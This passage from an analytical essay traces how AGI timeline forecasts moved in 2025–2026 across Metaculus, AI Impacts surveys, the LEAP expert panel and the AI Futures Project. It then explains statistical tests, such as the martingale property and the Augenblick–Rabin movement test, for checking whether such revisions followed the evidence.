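Companies might have trained models more instead of having them think longer, since they pay for training once but for thinking on every question. But Ord estimates that the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models may get as little as a millionth of the benefit that next-word prediction gets from the same computing power. A model learning to predict existing text gets a correction at every word, while a reasoning model may write hundreds of pages and then learn only whether its final answer was right.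 That yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and less when success is rare, averaging about 0.08 bits if one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Ord relied on what companies had made public, so his exact ratio is uncertain, but the method itself makes training much less efficient.

Wiblin adds that some older worries became common again. AI systems looked increasingly capable in demonstrations but changed most workplaces little. They also don't build up skill on the job as a new employee does, a problem researchers call continual learning, and 2025 brought little visible progress on it.

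The last strand is about automating AI research, the step that would matter most for a sudden acceleration. Software engineering is only part of that research, so automating it completely would soon expose some other bottleneck. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A company whose AI writes nearly all its code might therefore only be keeping up its old pace. *AI 2027* had left this growing difficulty out of its first model, and including it pushed the forecast dates back by one to two years. That revision corrected a modelling mistake and was not a response to hype or capability news.

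Wiblin is not very confident in any of this. AI companies have always scaled up one method until the returns diminished and then found another, moving from next-word prediction to training on human feedback to reasoning. If they find a fourth, the overall trend will continue, and forecasters who predicted a slowdown because the returns from reasoning were diminishing will have been wrong.

Metaculus forecasters seem to have shared his caution. Their median estimate of the time remaining rose from 6.5 years at the start of 2025 to 7.9. If they had extrapolated the pace of the first reasoning models and then learned that two thirds of it was unrepeatable, the estimate would have risen to almost 20 years. Either they had never extrapolated the fast pace or they expected the companies to find something else to scale.

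### Over-reading o3, or bad news in 2025

The later dates have two possible explanations. Forecasters may have overreacted to o3's scores and corrected this over the following months. Or their dates at the start of 2025 may have been reasonable given the evidence available at the time, and they moved them later because new evidence that year showed that models generalised less well and were less useful than expected.

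Most median forecasts of 2025 benchmark results were close to the actual results, according to Epoch AI's review of that year. Benchmarks are the easiest place to look for overreaction to o3, and overreaction should have made these forecasts too high. The forecasts were made after o3 was announced, though not necessarily by the people who answered the Metaculus AGI questions.

Progress on tests did not slow down either. The written version of Wiblin's episode, published by 80,000 Hours, discusses Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best available model's score rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and GPT-5's score was in line with the faster trend. Wiblin suspects that much of the acceleration came from the extra thinking time and may not last. Still, anyone who pushed back a date in August because they thought GPT-5 showed that AI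 had hit a wall was relying on a claim that the index contradicts. Wiblin also rejects this claim, which he says circulated mainly in the media and among academics.

The remaining candidates for real bad news are generalisation and usefulness, where the evidence is weaker. It consists of common experience with the models, one employee's remark, and a quotation from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models were getting more impressive quickly and more useful slowly. No index measures usefulness the way Epoch's measures test scores. The claim is plausible, but impressions like this spread through a community whether or not anyone has checked them.

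Eight of the 16 months of excess delay on the strict question were added in the three months after 9 August. Disappointment with GPT-5 is an obvious possible cause, but disappointment with the year as a whole would have had the same effect on the median. The *AI 2027* team's new forecasting model can't have contributed much, since it appeared in December, when the median had already moved by 23 of the 28 months.

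The shape of forecasters' probability curves may also explain part of the speed-up after August. Wiblin argues that 2028 to 2032 is a make-or-break period, because the industry can grow until then by drawing chips, electricity and staff away from other uses, but will have little left to take afterwards. A forecaster who agrees will give each year after 2032 a lower chance than each year before it. Suppose the median is the start of July 2032 and bad news takes eight percentage points off the chance of arrival by any later date. The median moves 12 months later if the forecaster's curve rises by eight points every year, but 18 months later if the rise drops to four points a year after 2032. The strict median crossed the end of 2032 between August and November, so the same loss of confidence could have moved it further in those months than in the spring.

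The strict date kept moving later, slipping by five months between 4 November and the turn of the year, three more than the passing of time explains. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and Wiblin reports that many people thought it was changing the outlook for autonomous work. If forecasters were reacting to each launch, the date should have moved earlier in December. They may have responded slowly, or the date may have moved earlier in late November, but by less than it had already slipped that month.

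The two readings differ on whether forecasters could have known better in January 2025. They probably could not have known how far the new method would generalise, since instruction training had carried over to other tasks and nobody had yet tried the new method at scale. Their bet was reasonable even though it failed, so it was not hype. They had more evidence about cost. It was already clear that the models were using far more computing power on each answer, and that an increase from almost nothing could not be repeated at the same price. Forecasters who treated all of o3's improvement as a trend made an avoidable mistake, even if they could not yet have estimated its size.

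The information reading therefore explains more of the 2025 delay, though some of the delay was a correction of over-optimism about costs. The case is far from strong, because the size of the first move is unknown, so nobody can calculate what share of it the later months reversed. Commentators' pessimism was also short-lived. 80,000 Hours added a note saying that many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026. If the bad news of 2025 had been as solid as it felt, outweighing it so soon should have taken a lot of good news.

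### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts surveyed researchers for the fourth time while the platforms were reacting to the first reasoning models. Its website presents the results under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that describes advanced AI as uncertain, unsafe and "sooner than we thought". The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on how worried AI researchers are. According to the article, AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

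| Forecast | October 2023 survey | December 2024 survey | Change in the date | Fall in time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2047 (24 years) | 2042 (18 years) | 5 years earlier | 25% |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2116 (93 years) | 2098 (74 years) | 18 years earlier | 20% |

The HLMI forecast, expressed as a constant yearly chance, rose from about 2.8% to 3.8%. The five-year revision was smaller than the 13-year revision between 2022 and 2023, but it came in only 14 months. The two dates again moved by very different numbers of years and similar proportions. Multiplying the five-year change by 3.7, the ratio that matched the two changes in the previous round, gives 18.5 years, close to the actual 18. Because the change was only five years, rounding alone could have produced or prevented this match.

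Over roughly the same period, from the spring or early summer of 2023 to the start of 2025, the strict Metaculus date moved by three months, while the researchers' HLMI date moved by five years. The time remaining until the Metaculus date nevertheless fell by between a fifth and a quarter, about the same proportion as the time remaining until the researchers' date. The gap between the two dates shrank from about 16 years to 11.

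The two surveys are reasonably comparable, though less so than their sample sizes suggest. According to Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, the questions have been almost identical in every round, with minor edits and some additions. AI Impacts again wrote to authors from the same six venues, this time those who had published in 2023. It sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, compared with 15% the year before. Grace cites a study of 199 surveys that suggests a rate of about 10% for a mailing of that size, so the drop is not alarming in itself. It would weaken the comparison if the people who dropped out between the two rounds had forecast different dates from those who stayed.

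The screening is a larger concern. AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, which cut the sample by almost a quarter, from 2,052 to 1,580. If it screened the 2023 answers less strictly, part of the five years could come from the change in procedure. AI Impacts also thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, their growing absence would have made the revision look smaller than it was.

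In 2023, the researchers' dates moved but their estimates of the danger did not, which supported that year's result. The same argument can't be made for December 2024, when both moved. The median answer to the main question about extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power rose from 5% to 10%, and support for a "much slower" pace of development rose from 5% to 9%. A shift in the sample or in the general mood would produce this pattern.

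They would also move together if researchers had reasoned that a nearer date leaves less time to make AI safe. The doubling makes the change in opinion look larger than it was, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred respondents had switched from that group to an answer of 5%, the combined median would have fallen below 10%.

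### Before or after o3?

The survey ran in December, so every respondent answered at least 80 days after o1-preview and at least 20 days before R1. OpenAI announced o3's results on 20 December. AI Impacts had kept its 2023 survey open for two weeks, and a survey of that length starting on 1 December would have closed before the announcement. One that fell entirely after the announcement would have had to start on the 20th and run through Christmas, an unusual time to survey 20,000 academics. Most answers therefore probably came before o3, but the month alone does not prove it.

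The five-year revision is therefore weak evidence of a reaction to o3, and would be only slightly better evidence of a reaction to o1-preview. The two surveys were fourteen months apart, during which several companies caught up with GPT-4 and cheaper models spread. The researchers had also been moving their dates earlier since before reasoning models appeared. The survey is most useful as a baseline. If AI Impacts confirms that the answers came before 20 December, the survey shows what some 1,600 researchers thought just before the o3 announcement, which started the excitement of early 2025.

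### Published 21 months later

The 2024 results appeared about 21 months after the last answer, compared with less than three months for the 2023 results. In AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), a forum thread asking for recent surveys, Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the new results "should be out soon". They were still "coming soon" in her FAQ, which the AI Impacts blog published on 31 October.

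The delay in publication does not make the survey a worse record of opinion in December 2024, because respondents could not revise their answers after GPT-5 came out. In a history of opinion, its 2042 date belongs next to the Metaculus forecast from the start of 2025.

The survey was already out of date as a guide to current opinion when it was published. Portfolio reported the figures in October 2026 alongside many warnings from people inside AI companies, and argued that the figures' age did not make them less important. That is fair for its point that researchers' fears go back years, but wrong for the forecast dates, because the respondents had not seen R1, GPT-5 or any of the agents of 2026. Even a researcher who was unmoved by these systems and still thought HLMI was 18 years away would have said 2044 by September 2026.

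The delay mattered most to people comparing sources while the forecasts were swinging. From January 2024 until September 2026, AI Impacts' newest published date for HLMI was 2047. At the turn of 2026, a reader using that date would have put the gap between AI researchers and the strict Metaculus question at about 14 years. Based on the latest answers AI Impacts had collected but not yet published, the gap was about nine years.

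## 2026: the expert panel asked again, and the platforms beside it

AI Impacts' surveys are a year or more apart, and the results of the last one took 21 months to appear. The Forecasting Research Institute built the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to survey the same people much more often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts. The panel had completed ten waves by July 2026.

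| Wave | Fielding period | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | summer 2025 | AI progress in general |
| 2 | 18 August to 15 September 2025 | science and medicine |
| 3 | autumn 2025 | adoption and social impact |
| 4 | 20 November to 20 December 2025 | AI research and development |
| 5 to 7 | between December 2025 and April 2026 | security and geopolitics, the economy, robotics |
| 8 | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | AGI dates and overall impact |
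| 9 | 19 May to 10 June 2026 | risks |
| 10 | 16 June to 7 July 2026 | benefits |

From Wave 2 to Wave 10, a new wave began every 38 days on average, but most of the questions were new. The median expert could give a low forecast for a coding test in December and an early date for AGI in April without having become more optimistic, since they might have given both answers in either month. Comparing similar questions can also mislead. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the forecast date for automation was 69 years later when the question asked about all jobs instead of all tasks.

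Incomplete turnout also makes the waves hard to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 of the 339 experts, 58 of the 60 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. If a different fifth of the experts skips each wave, the group's median can move even though nobody has changed their mind. Only comparing the same people's answers to the same question avoids both problems.

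The Forecasting Research Institute has reported one such comparison. Wave 8 repeated a question from Wave 1 about AI's impact by 2040, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes this as the first such update. In Waves 9 and 10, panelists made forecasts conditional on scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress like those in Wave 1, but they did not estimate again how likely each scenario was. For example, the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports their forecasts of American life expectancy in each scenario.

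### AI's impact by 2040, asked twice

The repeated question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at Level 10, the top of the scale. Panelists divided 100% probability among the levels AI might reach by 2040. Someone who put half on Level 7 and half on Level 8 would have an expected level of 7.5.

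The institute compared the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves, and reported the public's change alongside theirs.

| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to the average expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level, for example from "decade" to "century". The superforecasters' rise is equivalent to moving 39 points. If each level is ten times as rare as the one below it, the experts went from expecting the kind of technology that comes along every 72 years to the kind that comes along every 115. The superforecasters went from 32 years to 78, and the public from 15 to 18.

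About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If those figures describe the 264 matched panelists, about 40 people made a large move up and 29 a large move down. A split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five if large moves were equally likely in both directions. Some of the large moves are probably noise, since few people could reproduce a distribution over ten levels that they wrote nine months earlier.

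The average changes are more reliable than the large individual moves. If individual changes roughly follow a bell curve, 26% of people moving by more than one level implies a standard deviation of about 0.9. At least 204 of the 264 people must be experts, because the panel has only 60 superforecasters. The standard error of the average change is therefore about 0.06 for experts (0.9/√204) and about 0.12 for superforecasters. Both averages rose by more than three times their standard error, so the rises are unlikely to be due to chance. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.19 more than the experts', but this difference is only about one and a half times its standard error and could be due to chance.

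The change is easier to see in the level each person considered most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters had been "technology of the decade", with 38%, but by spring it was "technology of the century", with 43%.

By then the superforecasters averaged 7.89, almost exactly the experts' average the summer before. Nine months of news seems to have roughly halved the gap between LEAP's two groups, from 0.36 to 0.17, although this narrowing is the same uncertain 0.19 noted earlier. Four months of argument in the 2022 tournament did not bring superforecasters and experts together, but that disagreement was about different questions and partly between different people.

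The rise means the panel's average opinion changed. The question always refers to 2040, so a forecaster who had seen nothing surprising should have lowered their figure slightly, because AI had nine fewer months to reach a high level. This is the best evidence of revision from any of the expert surveys, since AI Impacts' only published comparison of the same people covers 49 researchers who answered in 2016 and 2019. But the change was in the expected effect on society, and an expert could raise that forecast because companies are adopting AI faster, without expecting AGI any sooner.

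### When panelists predict each other's votes

Another Wave 1 question led to a correction. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at that time, choose each description as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. In its first published results, in November 2025, the institute presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

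An expected share of the vote can be higher or lower than the probability of winning it. Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance of progress so fast that 90% of the panel votes "rapid", and a 90% chance of slower progress in which 15% still vote "rapid". The expected vote for "rapid" is 22.5% (0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 15), although the expert gives it only a 10% chance of winning. An expert who is certain that "rapid" will win narrowly, with 40% of the votes, should answer 40% rather than 100%.

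Critics, including titotal, persuaded the Forecasting Research Institute that it had misdescribed the panel's answers. The institute changed the wording in its report and in its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The new wording is that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. A few days later titotal, who had predicted in 2023 that an AI bubble would burst, published a detailed analysis of the error.

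The institute used the panel's vote because nobody can measure directly whether progress has been "rapid", while a vote produces a number that forecasters can be rewarded for predicting. That is a reason to ask the question, but it doesn't justify reading the answers as probabilities. Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot, including AI that could do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. A panelist who expected less still had to choose "slow" as the closest match.

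None of this undermines the repeated question, which asked directly how likely each level was. It would matter if the institute repeated the scenario question. A rise from 23% to 30% would show that experts expected more votes for "rapid", which could happen without any change in how likely they thought that scenario was to win.

Wave 8's AGI question also relies on the panel's opinion, but it asks for the probability of a definite event, that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave the event an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters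 also gave 80%, with a date of 2047.

The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that the event happens this century, and so leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (50/80), which is halfway between its 50% and 75% points, or around 2057. This date is approximate, since the medians of separate answers need not fit together exactly. The institute has not reported asking this question before, so this forecast can only serve as a baseline for measuring later revisions.

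### A forecast nearly overtaken during the survey

Wave 8 also came close to being an accidental experiment, because a relevant result came out before the survey closed. One question asked panelists to predict the longest task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, as measured by METR in the time a human expert would need. When the wave opened on 20 April 2026, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

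That was already above the public's forecast for December and only 18 minutes below the experts'. With more than seven months to go, a further gain of about 10% would pass the experts' median. METR needs time to test a model, so Mythos existed before its score appeared. The 1.5-hour baseline described METR's published results, and the best systems may already have been well ahead of it when the panel began answering.

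The institute also asked when a model would manage tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, which fits poorly with the experts' short-run forecast. They expected task length to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the eight months to the end of December, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, a model would reach eight hours around September 2027. Superforecasters said 2028, which fits better with their own short-run forecast, and the public said 2037.

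Some experts may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, perhaps because of a chip shortage. They are at least as likely to have answered the two questions separately. The published baseline gave them a number to start from when predicting December, and they may have based the later date on a general feeling about how far away AI was.

Comparing answers from before and after 8 May could show how quickly the news changed forecasts, because the same panel was answering the same question when a directly relevant result appeared. But the institute's summary gives only one median per group for the whole period, which could hardly have shown a reaction. Only four of the 22 days fell on or after 8 May, so if answers arrived evenly, about 18% came from those days. Even if every late respondent had given a very high figure, the combined median would have moved only to the 61st percentile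 of the earlier answers. A comparison by date would also need care, because people who answer at the last minute may differ from those who answer at once.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert in Wave 4 expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the wave closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the four leading models at the time of the question had already solved three between them. The result was still far above the experts' forecast for 2026. The institute has not reported asking the question again, so it's unknown how much the experts revised their forecast.

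The timing was closer in Wave 9, which closed on 10 June 2026. Panelists forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median answer was a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports. The order did not meet the question's conditions, because both models had already been released. It would still have been relevant to anyone estimating how soon a government might act, but the forecasts came too early to reflect it, even though the panel meets almost monthly.

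### Metaculus and Manifold over the same months

The table continues the Metaculus record from the end of 2025 and adds Manifold's copy of the strict question. Manifold's dates are means, so only their changes over time can be compared with Metaculus's.

| Day of the reading | Source and question | Date | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn of the year 2025–26 | Metaculus 5121 (strict) | about November 2033 | 7.9 years |
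| 26 February 2026 | Metaculus 5121 (strict) | April 2033 | 7.1 years |
| 15 March 2026 | Metaculus 5121 (strict) | September 2032 | 6.5 years |
| Undated, probably spring 2026 | Metaculus 5121 (strict) | August 2032 | |
| 26 July 2026 | Metaculus 5121 (strict) | October 2032 | 6.2 years |
| 4 November 2025 | Metaculus 3479 (weak) | November 2027 | 2.0 years |
| Undated, probably spring 2026 | Metaculus 3479 (weak) | 11 April 2028 | |
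| 26 July 2026 | Metaculus 3479 (weak) | 23 August 2028 | 2.1 years |
| 15 December 2025 | Manifold's copy of 5121 | mid-January 2036 | 10.1 years |
| 18 April 2026 | Manifold's copy of 5121 | mid-May 2036 | 10.1 years |

The July values come from Metaculus's list of AGI questions. The other 2026 values come from Longterm Wiki's saved copies of Metaculus pages: *Metaculus Question* for February, *When will the first general AI system be devised* for March, and *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* for the undated values. The undated copy shows 1,700 forecasters, compared with about 1,800 on the same question in July, so it most likely predates July.

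The strict date moved 14 months earlier between the start of the year and 15 March, and half of that change came in the last 17 days. This reversed half of the 28-month delay that had built up during 2025. In mid-March the median was 6.5 years away, the same as at the start of 2025.

The fall could be a slow response to Claude Opus 4.5, which had not stopped the delay in December, or a quick response to events in the new year. Two readings between January and mid-March are too few to tell which.

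The strict date hardly changed after mid-March. By 26 July it was about a month later, although METR had published the Mythos result in between. The time remaining fell by about a quarter of a year, so forecasters did not simply push the date back as the months passed, but there was nothing like the sharp drops of 2022.

The weak question moved in the opposite direction. Its date slipped by nine months between 4 November and 26 July, about as much time as had passed, so AGI in this sense stayed about two years away. Over the same period the strict date moved eight months earlier. If both questions depended only on how fast AI was progressing, their dates should have moved in the same direction. One possible reason they didn't is doubt, already reasonable in 2025, that anyone would bother to run all the weak question's tests on a single system.

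Between December and April, the expected date in Manifold's market *When will the first general AI system be devised* moved later by four months, while the Metaculus date for the same event moved earlier by more than a year. Manifold's page showed 23 traders on both days, so a single bet could have caused the change. The disagreement with Metaculus is therefore not evidence of a wider difference of opinion.

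The panel and Metaculus are easier to compare if both forecasts refer to the same year. On 9 August 2025, the strict Metaculus median implied a 79% chance of AGI by the end of 2040, assuming a constant yearly chance. The implied chance was 73% at the turn of the year and 79% again on 15 March 2026. The real curve has a different shape, but the return to the August level doesn't depend much on the exact percentages.

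Two surveys of Metaculus forecasters, one in August and one in March, would have found almost no change. LEAP's two waves, a little further apart, found a modest rise in expected impact. We can't tell whether the LEAP panel also became more sceptical in the autumn and then reversed, because nobody asked it in between. If it did, the 0.20 and 0.39 understate how much the panelists' opinions moved.

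The panel and the Metaculus forecasters answered different questions, so their results don't show that the panel responded to news that Metaculus forecasters ignored. The 2025 setback was about whether a system could soon do the whole range of human intellectual work. A panelist could take that setback seriously and still expect existing kinds of AI to change society more than they had thought. To compare how quickly the two groups revise their forecasts, the institute would have to ask one of Metaculus's questions more than once, preferably only a wave or two apart. It could also use its new AGI question if Metaculus opened a copy of it.

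### Forecasts made by machines

AI programs have become good forecasters, so it is unclear whose opinions the Metaculus median now represents. With about 1,900 forecasters on the strict question, the site's formula gives the newest 60 forecasts roughly half the weight. If the site counted AI programs' forecasts, 60 programs updating daily could move the median almost at once, even if no human forecaster had reacted.

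AI programs' forecasts probably don't count toward the Metaculus community prediction. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) announced FutureEval, a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with human ones. It uses the Metaculus community as one of its human baselines and runs separate tournaments for programs, with $175,000 a year in prizes. The comparison would make little sense if the community prediction included the programs' forecasts. However, the announcement does not state a rule, and programs do compete with people in some of the site's contests. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, programs took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended on 5 September 2026. People can also ask a chatbot for a forecast and enter it as their own, so excluding the programs' accounts would not keep out all AI-generated forecasts.

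On 11 September the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which several language models estimate the risk of catastrophes and update their estimates in close to real time, as described in its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The dashboard covers some of the same subjects as LEAP's Wave 9, in which the experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. It could show whether the models revise faster than the panel, but only on questions of risk.

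Speed would not make such forecasts reliable on AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says the best programs now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unknown how well that skill carries over to less ordinary questions. Programs tested about a year earlier did much worse on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first.

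LEAP's Wave 5 included a question about how soon machines would overtake the superforecasters. The institute published a full report and a short summary in February 2026, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) criticized the two for giving very different accounts. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because its business is human superforecasting. Still, the dispute is a reason for caution about revisions known only from a summary, as the Wave 8 results mostly are.

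### The modellers who changed their dates in five days

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts roughly every quarter. It is a handful of people with a detailed model, so its dates don't represent a wider group of experts, but they are a useful example of very quick revision. On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI had caused most of the acceleration.

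Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. Eli Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to his statement in Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The team named METR's study as the biggest single cause of the change. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to such a large speed-up by November.

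Zvi thought that many of those who changed their forecasts were making updates they should have made earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before. If he is right, the five-day lag understates the delay, because much of the evidence had been public for longer. The team could reply that an outside investigation deserves more trust than a company's account of its own progress.

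It is hard to know how much to trust it. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Other data from the same month suggest slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that test results greatly exaggerate the length of real research tasks AI can handle. It cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of tasks AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's extended trend would predict.

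LEAP's Wave 10 closed four months before METR's study, and the last dated Metaculus readings are from July. Neither can show whether a larger group of forecasters found the study as persuasive as the AI Futures team did.

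## Statistical tests of whether the revisions followed evidence

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or a deadline passes. Revisions can be checked sooner, because a forecaster who responds sensibly to evidence doesn't keep revising in a predictable direction. Two economists have turned this idea into a statistical test, and two bloggers have looked for predictable changes in Metaculus's forecasts.

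### Why a probability should have no predictable direction

A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance today but expects to give it 40% next week already has a reason to say 40% now. A rational probability therefore equals the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, each weighted by its likelihood. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The forecast may change a great deal, but its average change, judged beforehand, is zero.

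Revisions can average zero without rises and falls being equally likely. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a post by SimonM, gives the example of forecasting whether a ten-sided die, rolled once a day for ten days, will ever come up 0. The chance is 65% before the first roll, and each day without a 0 lowers it, to 61%, 57%, 52%, 47%, 41%, 34%, 27%, 19%, 10% and finally zero.

That forecast is correct every day, even though it keeps falling. As with the earlier forecaster who gave AGI a 10% chance each year, the likely small falls are balanced by an unlikely jump to 100%. The forecast falls without ever jumping in about 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰), and anyone who saw only those cases might think the forecaster updated too slowly. Many AI questions have the same form because they ask whether something will happen by a deadline.

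A median date does not have to be a martingale, because a forecaster can rationally expect it to move. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 60% chance of arriving in 2060, and expects an experiment next year to settle which it will be. The median is 2060 now and has a 40% chance of falling to 2030, so the forecaster should expect it to move 12 years earlier on average (0.4 × 30). The expected change in the probability of arrival in 2030 is zero, because that probability has a 40% chance of rising to 100% and a 60% chance of falling to zero. With the two percentages swapped, the median starts at 2030 and should be expected to move 12 years later. The fall in Metaculus dates in 2022 and 2023 and their rise in 2025 are therefore not proof of error.

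The tests below all assume the martingale principle, which not everyone accepts. Kevin Dorst, a professor at MIT, argues that it can be rational to predict which way your own beliefs will change, and he applies this mainly to political polarization. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* responds to his argument. If he is right, predictable drift in a probability would not always be a mistake.

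### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives a test that needs only the forecasts. It compares belief movement, the sum of the squared changes in a probability, with the fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability, so it is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so people who revise their forecasts a lot should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

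The proof takes one line of algebra. When a forecast goes from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The forecaster knows 2p − 1 before the news arrives, and the average of q is p, so the product averages zero. The difference is positive whenever a forecast moves towards 50%, so excess movement across many questions means that forecasts move towards 50% more than they should.

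A forecast might rise from 0.2 to 0.6 after a product launch, fall back to 0.2, and end at 0 when the event fails to happen. The movement is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36. Uncertainty falls from 0.16 to zero, so movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty by 0.20. A perfectly rational forecaster can produce this sequence, even though it looks like hype.

Suppose a forecast starts at 20% and news can change it in only a few ways. It has a one-in-three chance of rising to 60%, and otherwise it drops to zero. From 60%, it is equally likely to rise to 100% or return to 20%. If it returns to 20%, the event then has a one-in-five chance of happening. Each forecast equals the probability-weighted average of the values that might follow it.

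| Path of the forecast | Chance of this path | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% → 0% | 66.7% | 0.04 |
| 20% → 60% → 100% | 16.7% | 0.32 |
| 20% → 60% → 20% → 0% | 13.3% | 0.36 |
| 20% → 60% → 20% → 100% | 3.3% | 0.96 |

The average movement, weighted by the chances, is exactly 0.16. The spike that reverses occurs about one time in eight, and the many quiet paths, which have less movement than average, offset it. A single path therefore proves almost nothing. Augenblick and Rabin derive a limit that a rational forecaster's movement on one question exceeds at most 5% of the time. For a forecast starting at 20%, the limit is about 2.2, which would take seven round trips between 20% and 60%. The limit is deliberately cautious and the true one is probably lower, but one or two reversals fall far below it.

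Too little movement is even harder to establish from one question. In the die example, the unbroken decline has a total movement of only 0.05, although uncertainty falls by 0.23. If the 0 comes up on the tenth day instead, the forecast jumps from 10% to 100% and the total movement is about 0.85. Such cases balance out only over many questions. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when the total movement across all questions is at least 3.

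In a test of 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events, movement in their forecasts was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. On the betting exchange Betfair, it was only about 5% greater, excluding very rapid price changes, and the forecasts of a baseball algorithm moved 7% too little. The volunteers' excess movement was partly a personal habit, since those with more of it in the first half of a year tended to have more in the second half.

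In their model, forecasts move too much when people overreact to new signals or give earlier evidence too little weight, and too little when people underreact. Hype should therefore appear as excess movement and sluggishness as a shortfall. But someone who completely ignores a piece of evidence still passes the test, because their forecasts match those of a rational person who never had it. A forecaster who had never heard of ChatGPT could pass easily, and so could a survey that nobody repeats for six years.

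Opposite errors can also cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Forecasters who moved too much after every minor release and too little after GPT-4 might have about the right amount of movement overall.

### Day-to-day changes on Metaculus

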